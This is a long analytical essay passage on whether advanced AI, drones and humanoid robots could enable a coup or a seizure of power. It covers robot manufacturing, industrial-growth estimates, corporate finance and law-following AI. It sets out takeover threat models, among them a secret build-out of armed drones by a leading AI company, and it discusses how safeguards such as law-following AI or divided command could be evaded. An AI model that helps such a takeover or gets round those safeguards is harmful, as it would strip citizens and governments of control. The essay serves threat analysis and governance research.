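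Fighting a battle is easier to automate than policing a country. A drone can destroy a lorry, but a government has to search houses, make arrests, guard prisoners and clear streets, ideally without killing so many people that the rest of the country rebels. Britain tried a cheaper method in Iraq in the 1920s, when it put the Royal Air Force in charge of security and bombed rebellious villages instead of garrisoning them. The policy let Britain withdraw many of its troops, but it still needed locally recruited soldiers, armoured cars and officers on the ground who could identify individual villages. Drones are cheaper and far more precise than biplanes, so a ruler who was willing to kill freely might manage with fewer people than the RAF needed. He might need very few for the seizure of power itself, which may last only a few days.

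### Whether judgement and organisation stay scarce

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) use the economics of machine learning to argue that AI will make people more important to armies. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they divide a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement. Businesses often have both, but armies at war may lack them because enemies hide and deceive, and commanders may disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex and enemies to attack those armies' data and judgement, and they do not expect quick robotic wars.

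In the formal model of *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, better prediction makes judgement more valuable only if judgement is not too difficult. In complicated settings, the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the whole decision.

Expert-level AI would remove much of the basis for the argument. Deciding which of two bridges to defend, given a general's aims, is partly a matter of judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, but it is also a specialist's skill, and expert-level AI would have most such skills by definition. Someone would still have to set the aims, but one ruler can do that. He could not rule on every case himself, so his machines would have to infer his wishes in millions of situations he had never considered, and they would sometimes get them wrong. He could lose a war or a province because of such errors, but they would not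 give anyone else the power to refuse his orders, the power that has limited rulers until now.

The part of the argument about data is stronger. Even an excellent analyst will reach false conclusions from false reports, and people who fear a government have reason to mislead it. Dictators also get false reports from subordinates who tell them what they want to hear. Replacing those subordinates with machines might make internal reports more accurate, but the public would still mislead the government.

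Rules can also require human judgement that disappears in practice. According to an essay on nuclear command and control from CSIS, a Washington research institute, the line between machine prediction and human judgement will become increasingly blurred. There is some evidence of this from Gaza, where staff sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, according to intelligence officers interviewed by the Israeli magazine +972 in a report from April 2024. The Israeli military disputed the account. If the account is accurate, officers formally made these decisions but had almost no time to object.

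The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives a different reason to expect delay. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he sets out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Very few navies mastered aircraft carriers, because they had to pay for the ships, retrain crews, rewrite tactics and promote pilots over gunnery officers. Horowitz expects younger organisations that experiment to change faster than old ones with a fixed idea of their main task. If he is right, an army could buy excellent AI and get little from it for years.

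Expert-level AI could do some of the work of adapting an army to machines, such as writing new tactics and designing the training. It would do less about officers who stand to lose their commands, and they would have even more reason to resist if they suspected that the machines were meant to make the army dispensable. These obstacles offer less protection against a new force. A presidential guard made up of machines from the start would have no old habits to unlearn and no existing officers to displace. It would still need testing with real equipment in the field, which takes time and is hard to hide.

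### Machines that follow the law, and commands that are divided

Machines that refuse unlawful orders can make a coup less likely to succeed. Suppose two of the ten battalions near the capital are machines that will not take part in any coup. An officer who joins the coup then needs five of the other seven human commanders to join too. If he again gives each a 50% chance of joining, he would estimate the chance of success at 23%, compared with 50% in an all-human army. He would have to think each colleague about 75% likely to join before he joined himself.

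Forethought recommends that AI in government and the armed forces follow the law, that armies buy their AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the legal case for AI that follows the law, and use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that serves its principal without regard for the law. Law-following AI might even refuse illegal orders more reliably than a soldier, who may obey one because he fears his sergeant.

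Dividing command over the machines would make a plotter depend on other people again, though on fewer than in a human army. If five people each command two of ten machine battalions, a plotter among them needs only two of the others to control six battalions, and three people can easily conspire in private. In a human army he would need six battalion commanders, and the thousands of soldiers under them would also have to obey. A divided force may also fight less well, as armies organized to prevent coups often have. Software could reduce this problem if the separate commands shared information while each kept its own power to refuse orders.

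It is hard to specify how an AI should follow the law. Forethought considers training AI to act on the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, but this would give those people far too much power. Training it to defer to a committee of interpreters, much as officials defer to courts, would let the committee stage a coup. If the AI interprets the text itself, a plotter can look for loopholes, perhaps with AI advisers to help him find arguments that the military systems will accept. The report's most confident recommendation is to put enormous effort into testing systems on strange and controversial cases beforehand. However, secret loyalties or intruders could still make the systems behave differently in a crisis than they did in the tests.

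Law-following AI also gives little protection against a leader who changes the law first. If he has packed the courts and obtained emergency powers from a compliant legislature, his orders may be formally lawful, and law-following machines would carry them out. Human soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds even when the law allowed it. To copy that reluctance, designers would have to give military systems some moral judgement, and armies may not want machines that decide which legal orders to disobey.

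The rules would also need the support of leaders whose power they limit. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while taking over, but it expects some to be harder to remove, such as contract terms that the AI supplier enforces by technical means. It also thinks leaders who do not yet know who would benefit from a coup have good reason to agree to limits on each other. It therefore urges governments to adopt the rules before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while those who might want to break them still depend on other people's consent.

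## Robots, weapons and the factories that make them

Software alone can cut off a city's electricity or freeze its bank accounts, but it can't search a house, guard a prisoner or hold a bridge unless it controls machines that can move. If an army already relies on such machines, an actor might take them over. Otherwise, the actor has to buy or make them, which takes mines, factories, repair shops and time.

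### From the mine to the ammunition depot

Attack drones and humanoid robots need many of the same parts, including batteries and electric motors that contain rare-earth magnets. According to the International Energy Agency, China produces about 94% of the strongest type of these magnets and more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Elon Musk said the restrictions were affecting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, have long led the market for the precision gears used in robot joints. Robots also need chips, which come from even fewer suppliers. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

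Assembly depends on skills that are hard to acquire quickly. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bottleneck in manufacturing is usually the person running the machine, who has learned the work one job at a time. Expert-level AI would know everything in the manuals, but little of what operators learn this way is written down.

Finished machines need constant support. The G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, runs for about two hours on a charge. Most small attack drones destroy themselves when they hit, so a force that flies 5,000 a day needs 5,000 new drones and warheads a day. The explosives come from a separate industry with its own shortages, so a company that owned every robot factory in the country could still be unable to arm its drones. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and its army did not award the contract for a new plant until November 2024.

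### Who makes them now

China has by far the most factory robots. It had 2,027,000 at work in 2024 and installed 295,000 that year, 54% of all installations worldwide, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts that stock at about 4.5 times Japan's, the second largest. American companies installed 38,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to preliminary figures in the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The federation estimates that China installed about ten times as many. China also makes a growing share of the robots it uses. Chinese makers held 57% of the domestic market in 2024, outselling foreign competitors for the first time, according to the Chinese state news agency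 Xinhua (2025).

Most of these robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, which can't patrol a street but can help make machines that do. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the world market for new installations at $16.7 billion, so the richest technology companies could afford a large share of a year's output. Creating the industry around the robots would take them much longer than buying the robots.

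Humanoid robots are still rare. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to build 5,000 in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, and that Bank of America expected companies worldwide to ship 18,000 in 2025. The research firm Omdia later estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 that year, with about 70% coming from two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, and around 150 robots from Tesla.

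Armies get drones in far larger numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million that year. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received over 1.5 million drones of various types the year before, and that this was not enough. China publishes no comparable figure for its military output, but the Shenzhen company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones. The US Army was buying only about 50,000 drones a year in late 2025, when it announced plans to acquire at least a million within two to three years.

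Ukraine and Russia both depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and electronics for their drones. China could therefore slow either side's production, and probably that of any private force that relied on the same suppliers. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components, which was unusual enough to make the news.

### What the machines can do, and at what cost

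*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Newer systems learn from recordings of people operating robots remotely, and can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Figure, an American robot maker, said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 11 months. But those robots did one repetitive task at a fixed station, and nobody was trying to stop them. A robot that searches houses has to cope with unfamiliar stairs, locked doors and people who push it over.

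In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls humanoid robots "not very useful right now" and leans toward blaming their AI more than their hardware. Binder agrees, and notes that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. If they are right, better AI could make existing robots far more useful almost immediately. But there would be few of them at first, and most were not built for rough treatment.

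Running a humanoid robot might initially cost about $18 an hour, based on estimates by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025). If a robot costs $100,000 and works around the clock for three years, the purchase price works out to about $3.80 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year adds the same again. Electricity adds about 3 cents, and Todd thought the AI might initially cost $10 an hour.

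Todd assumes that the price of a humanoid robot falls by 20% each time production doubles, roughly as it did for solar panels. After ten doublings, production is about a thousand times higher and the price is about 11% of its starting level. A $10,000 robot would cost less than 80 cents an hour for hardware, maintenance and electricity. Todd expects better algorithms to make the cost of the AI negligible within six years, so the total would be under $1 an hour. Because humanoids use only about a tenth of the material in a car, he thinks the price might eventually reach $2,000 and the hourly cost 20 cents.

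These figures depend heavily on how many hours the robot works. At 40 hours a week, the hardware and maintenance for a $100,000 robot cost about $32 an hour instead of $7.60. A guard or riot policeman spends much of his time waiting, so a robot in his place would look expensive by this measure. But a ruler who fears mutiny also values obedience, so he might buy robots long before they were cheaper than soldiers. Some robots are already cheap. Binder reports that Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for around $13,500.

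### The industrial explosion

The number of robots can't grow quickly while people have to build them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen if AI removed that limit. They expect rapid industrial growth to begin after AI has started to speed up its own development, and to be slower than AI progress, because factories take longer to build than models take to train. They divide this growth into three stages.

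In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch them work and tell them how to improve. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the average worker's output. Better-run organisations might triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. According to a commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objected on Twitter that Davidson and Hadshar might be underestimating how far the best workers outperform the average. Their estimate seems at least as likely to be too high, because an inexperienced welder would still lack practice even with excellent advice. A would-be ruler would also still depend heavily on human workers at this stage, and those workers could go on strike.

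In the second stage, robots build robots. A network of factories run entirely by AI would make the parts for more factories and robots, though no single machine would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly such a network could double. One is based on American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they put all of that added value into new capacity, they could double it in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

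The other estimate compares a robot's price with the value of its work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 of work a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But that price assumes the factories already exist, and building new ones quickly costs much more. After allowing for this, and for savings on human engineers and managers, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year. This is inconsistent with their appendix, where they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

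In the third stage, machines would become much smaller and copy themselves much faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think physical industry might eventually double in days or weeks. This is the weakest part of the argument, because insects show that physics allows fast replication but not that anyone could soon design tiny machines that also build tanks and power stations.

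Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so a country that made 10,000 humanoid robots a year would then make about ten million a year. This would take ten years if output doubled every year, but only ten months if it doubled every month.

| Time per doubling | Time for a thousandfold increase | Advantage from starting one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 60 years | 12% more |
| 1 year | 10 years | 2 times as much |
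| 3 months | 2.5 years | 16 times as much |
| 1 month | 10 months | about 4,100 times as much |

The robot population would probably double faster as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect its growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the population. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first doubling of the population took a year, a thousandfold increase would take about five and a half years, instead of ten at a constant growth rate.

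Converting existing factories could also save time. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a combined weight of about 135 billion kilograms. Todd calculates that if half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, the factories could make nearly a billion robots a year, and might reach that rate in under five years. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one reader guessed that it would take about a year with superhuman AI. Weight is a crude measure, though, because car plants don't have the machines to make some robot parts, such as fingers.

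### What sets the doubling time

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used a more detailed method. He combined US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others with data on the equipment each industry needs. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Binder finds that if AI and robots did all the work and the economy reinvested all its output, production could double roughly every year using 2017 production methods. If the economy reinvested half, doubling would take about 20 months.

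The existing economy can't start at that speed, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that production of machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double, because power stations are expensive and there is little spare output to redirect. Running all equipment day and night would cut the time to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays and levels of saving would raise it again to between four and five years. The next doubling would take about half as long.

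Energy and construction time therefore determine how fast the economy grows in Binder's model. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Oil is a bigger constraint than ore. Even large increases in mining costs would barely slow growth, but according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, building an economy four times larger would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would double in closer to two years than one.

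Chips may be a more serious limit than the model suggests. In the discussion of Part 1, one reader argued that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that money might not speed up construction enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a robot economy needs, but conceded that one of his larger categories could hide a bottleneck. Tables in dollars can miss such a bottleneck because they show how much an industry spends on a machine, but not whether only one company in the world can make it.

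The larger doubt is about the assumption of full automation. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum liked Binder's work but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion is possible and gave little indication of how likely it is. Binder also considers partial automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other tasks could move into it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But those workers could also refuse to do the task, which would be a serious problem for a dictator even if it matters little to an economist estimating growth.

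A few thousand capable robots might be enough to seize a capital, and in Binder's model the economy has more than 20 million by about the fourth year. A coup would therefore not require doubling a country's electricity supply. Limits on energy and construction matter more to an actor who wants to replace a whole workforce or outproduce foreign armies.

### Whether complex weapons are still hard to copy

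Large numbers of simple machines may not be enough against a modern air force. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli asked why states can't simply copy their rivals' best weapons. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's HMS Dreadnought. China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive spying and access to the world's suppliers.

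Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A warplane of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s had about 300,000. A small fault in one component can disable the rest, and engineers learn to find such faults by working together on earlier aircraft, which gives them experience that stolen blueprints don't include. China has since built large numbers of its own stealth fighter, the J-20, and two new types of Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. So catching up was possible, but it took a huge state many years.

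Cheap drones are a partial exception. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2016 that drones, too, would spread slowly, because effective ones needed advanced industry, communications networks and trained staff. That is still true of large drones such as the Predator, but hundreds of Ukrainian companies now assemble small ones from commercial parts. These small drones may become useless within months as the enemy learns to jam their radios. Ukraine's manufacturers keep up by talking constantly to soldiers at the front, and a newcomer can't buy that relationship.

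A private force with cheap drones might overpower police and politicians. It would have much more trouble protecting its factories from bombers and missiles, because it would need the kind of weapons that Gilli and Gilli found hard to copy. AI could eventually help it develop those weapons too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI would speed up research most where simulation works well, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. Developing jet engines and missiles takes both simulation and experiments of that kind. The cameras and microphones in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage could also record skilled workers' unwritten knowledge, but only for someone who already had access to the workers' factories.

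### From civilian robots to a private army

Building an army has always been slow and hard to hide, because it takes many people and some of them tell others. Forethought argues that superhuman AI could change this by designing weapons for robots to make, with no workers who might alert the authorities. Forethought calls this a "rapid, secret build-out". Of the four routes it describes to a coup with military AI, this is the only one that doesn't require the regular army to have automated first.

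The actor might be a company, as in Forethought's hypothetical scenario. A firm with far better AI than anyone else raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary customers. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, its chief executive has the robots make small armed drones, which he uses to take the capital city. Because nobody objects to a firm making warehouse robots, the company can build its factories openly and has to hide only their conversion to making weapons, which might be quick.

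Conversion to military production has been slow. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach its goal of one aircraft an hour until 1944, even though the US government paid for the plant and another company had already designed the bomber. Much of the delay came from training workers and changing tools. Robots that could learn a new task from a software update would avoid some of that delay. The quantities would also be small, since thousands of drones are less than a day's supply at the rate Ukraine planned to buy them in 2025.

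Explosives, realistic testing and the factories' power supply would be harder to arrange without the state's help. The scenario also assumes that a government would let one company gain such a lead in AI and industry without demanding control over either. It further assumes that nobody would notice the conversion in time to stop it. Forethought recommends close government oversight of weapons development with AI, and says private actors should certainly not pursue it alone.

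This path is easier for a head of state. Forethought suggests that he could abuse military procurement to equip a personal guard of robots. He already has a budget, ammunition and a lawful reason to buy weapons, so he would only need to hide the guard's purpose.

### Outgrowing everyone else

An actor with enough factories might be able to dominate other countries without attacking them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader in AI could do this by coming to produce almost everything. Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But if an economy can use its output to make more workers, such as robots, its growth may speed up as it gets larger, and a small lead would then widen.

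Forethought illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* determines how strongly size affects growth. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and *k* is 1/40 per year. After ten years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the leader is three times as large. After 19 years they are 40 and 1.9, and it is 21 times as large. In year 20 the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits intervene.

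Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks this is plausible, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

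The spread of technology is a stronger objection. Other countries can copy inventions without paying to discover them, and most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by helping factories abroad, in Germany for instance, to build robots. Washington would have to block a lot of profitable business to stop them. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power and automated the government might be willing and able to do this. In that case, a coup in one country could lead to dominance over the others.

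The leader in AI may not lead in industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial race that follows. China's lead in robots, magnets and batteries makes this a practical concern for the United States.

Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and finds this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of it would have to double its capital nine times, to $512 trillion, to get ahead. In Forethought's scenario, a rival matches the company's AI after nine months, so the company's factories and robots would have to double every month. The author expected slower growth, but later judged this pace more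 plausible if AI had first gone through a period of rapid self-improvement. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years, and would have to keep its monopoly on AI and its government's tolerance for that whole time.

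## What money can and cannot buy

Even a rich AI company might not be able to buy all the factories, chips and soldiers it lacks. In a 2021 *Fireside Friday* post on his blog, A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry, the historian Bret Devereaux compared states with Walmart, then the world's largest company by revenue. Walmart took in about $525 billion a year but kept only $14.88 billion as profit. If it had spent all its profit on a private army for several years, it might have matched the Netherlands, which had a military budget of $12.1 billion. It could not have matched Canada, which had a budget of $22.2 billion.

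### The comparison in 2026

The richest companies' profits now compare much better with military budgets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, enough to cover Germany's entire 2026 defence budget of about €108 billion (roughly $125 billion). Part of the change comes from the choice of company. Walmart sells groceries at thin margins, and in 2019 Apple earned about $55 billion, nearly four times Walmart's profit.

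The largest states still have far more money than the largest companies. The United States budgeted about $1 trillion for defence in fiscal 2026, more than seven times Alphabet's profit. The federal government took in about $5.2 trillion in 2025, about forty times Alphabet's profit.

Profit also overstates what Alphabet could spend on an army. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use, so most of this year's construction spending does not reduce this year's profit. After about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, Alphabet had roughly $73 billion in cash left from that year, far less than Germany's budget. In mid-2026 it planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, but money spent on chips and buildings can't also pay soldiers. Even very profitable firms are looking for outside capital. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI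 expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Meta was seeking up to $95 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, shows how much the usual measures of a company's wealth can differ.

| Measure | Anthropic in 2026 | Whether the company could spend it |
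|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September | $33.2 billion | No, because operating costs were slightly higher |
| Net loss, first half | $80.7 billion | Mostly an accounting charge, with no cash paid out |
| Cash from operations, first half | $3.9 billion | Yes |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June | $131.7 billion | Yes, but it has promised suppliers far more |
| Market value, first day of trading | About $2 trillion | No, because it belongs to the shareholders |

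The revenue figure comes from *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), and the cash balance from *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026). Auditors don't normally audit part-year figures, even in a stock-market filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to notes that investors could convert into shares. The shares the company owed rose in value as the company did, and the accounts recorded the increase as a loss. The operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million.

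Market value is the least useful of these numbers for paying an army. Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion by selling new shares equal to about 5% of the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The next day its market value rose from about $1.5 trillion to about $2 trillion, but this gave the company no more money to spend. Its owners could not sell all their shares at that price, and the price would collapse if investors learned the company was planning to seize power.

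### Whose money it is

OpenAI depends heavily on investors. In 2025 it had $13 billion of revenue and spent $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts its total loss at about $38.5 billion, based on unpublished audited accounts. That loss must include items outside its ordinary operations, because it exceeds the $21 billion gap between spending and revenue.

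The figures for 2026 are unaudited and come from press reports. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as about $10 billion and its operating loss as $10.9 billion. OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reports that the company raised $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. At the 2026 rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

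Anthropic has much more room to spend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its cash in June and the proceeds of the share sale add up to about a quarter of those commitments, so it needs customers to keep paying or investors to keep buying shares to cover the rest.

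Many of these customers and investors also supply Anthropic. Nolan reports that nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company, and Nvidia agreed to buy another $10 billion of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). But that majority would not make Google deliver chips to a company that had turned against the government.

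### Buying chips and factories

An AI company can most easily spend its money on computing power, because many firms want to sell it. Buying is harder further up the supply chain, where there are fewer suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each market is by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, gallium production close to 9,800, and the machines that print the most advanced chips 10,000, because only one company makes them.

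A rich buyer can absorb most price rises. If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, tripling its price makes the chip only 2% more expensive. But if the supplier's government forbids the sale, production may stop no matter how much the buyer offers. China, for example, can block sales of rare-earth magnets by refusing export licences.

Money can eventually pay for alternatives to China's mineral refineries. Akimitsu finds that refining is much more geographically concentrated than mineral deposits, so other countries could end China's dominance by building their own refineries. This would take years, and the builder would need permits, land and power connections, all of which depend on a government.

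### Buying influence

Candidates who spend more tend to win, but donors also prefer candidates who already look likely to win. To separate the two effects, the economist Steven Levitt studied US House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that their personal qualities stayed roughly the same. He found in 1994 that an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, gained a candidate only about a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect of this contact in general elections was zero. They found effects in primaries and referendums, where voters can't rely on a party label.

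The AI industry's main political group, Leading the Future, also concentrated on primaries in 2026. The group, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national regulation. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

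These win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect. Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates who were already expected to win and lost most of its competitive races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a report in WIRED. Its best-known success was in a June primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. In South Carolina, two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

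Elon Musk gave roughly $290 million in 2024, mostly to elect Trump, and gained a role in the new administration with wide influence over federal agencies. His groups then spent about $20 million on a candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, who lost by ten points in April 2025. Musk left the administration that May and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days. In 2026 he spent more than $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of that went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

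Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political group, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and he lost. He won a Senate seat back in 2026. A national swing to the Democrats explains much of the 2026 results. Musk's candidates might have done worse without his money, but hundreds of millions of dollars could not overcome that swing.

Donors get more for their money when they try to stop a law than to pass one. A federal bill normally needs the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, so 41 senators can block it. Money also buys meetings. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman had a campaign group ask congressional offices for meetings with local supporters, and senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend if the group described them as donors. But a politician who accepts help can still change his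 mind. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, and he later backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Naudé (2025), in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, thinks wealth becomes power mainly in a way that election results don't show. He argues that technology billionaires gain influence by owning platforms, watching their users and shaping what people believe. He compares the ten countries with the most billionaires and finds that democracy has declined in several of them, including the United States and India. Democracy has stayed stable in Germany and Canada, which Naudé suggests is because their billionaires' fortunes come from older industries. The comparison can't show that billionaires caused the decline, because it covers only ten countries and they differ in many other ways. Even if he is right, these billionaires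 have gained influence over governments rather than command of them.

### Buying force

The Walmart comparison works only if someone would sell Walmart an army. A rich company can legally hire security guards, and the United States has over a million of them, more than its police officers. But guards have few legal powers that other citizens lack. All fifty states restrict private military activity, and the Supreme Court upheld such a ban in 1886. Federal law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns since 1986. Governments also license explosives and control the export of tanks, missiles and combat aircraft, so manufacturers can't simply sell these weapons to the highest bidder.

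Private military companies usually work for governments or with their permission. Devereaux notes that the chartered trading companies, which had their own armies, also owed their position to state privileges. A company that illegally recruited an army in secret would struggle to hide it, and if it used robots instead of soldiers, it would still need weapons that require a licence. Legal barriers matter much less to a head of state, who can buy weapons through the normal budget. They also matter less to a company with powerful friends in government, because officials decide who gets a licence and which laws to enforce.

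### Why a state's money is different

A company has to sell something to get money, while a state can demand it. Devereaux points out that the American tax agency cost $11.3 billion a year to run and collected about 300 times as much. Walmart kept less than three cents of each dollar it took in. This comparison overstates the state's advantage, because taxpayers can earn and pay such sums only if the state also provides courts, police and roads. But taxpayers who dislike these services can't switch to another provider without leaving the country, and Americans abroad may still owe tax.

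Most states can also create money. Between early 2020 and early 2022, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, roughly doubled its assets to nearly $9 trillion, mainly by creating money to buy bonds. Inflation limits how much money a government can create, but in an emergency the government can pay soldiers first and deal with rising prices later. A company can't create money, so if it runs out of cash, it has to persuade someone to lend it more.

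A state's most important financial power over a company is probably seizure. Money in a bank is a record of what the bank owes, and a government can order the bank not to pay. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, more than twice the cash Anthropic held in June 2026. Courts can restrain this power, as the US Supreme Court did in 1952 when it made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized, but they would be unlikely to help a company in open revolt. The company might keep some wealth in cryptocurrency, but its chip suppliers and power companies would still have bank accounts and offices that the government could reach.

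### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

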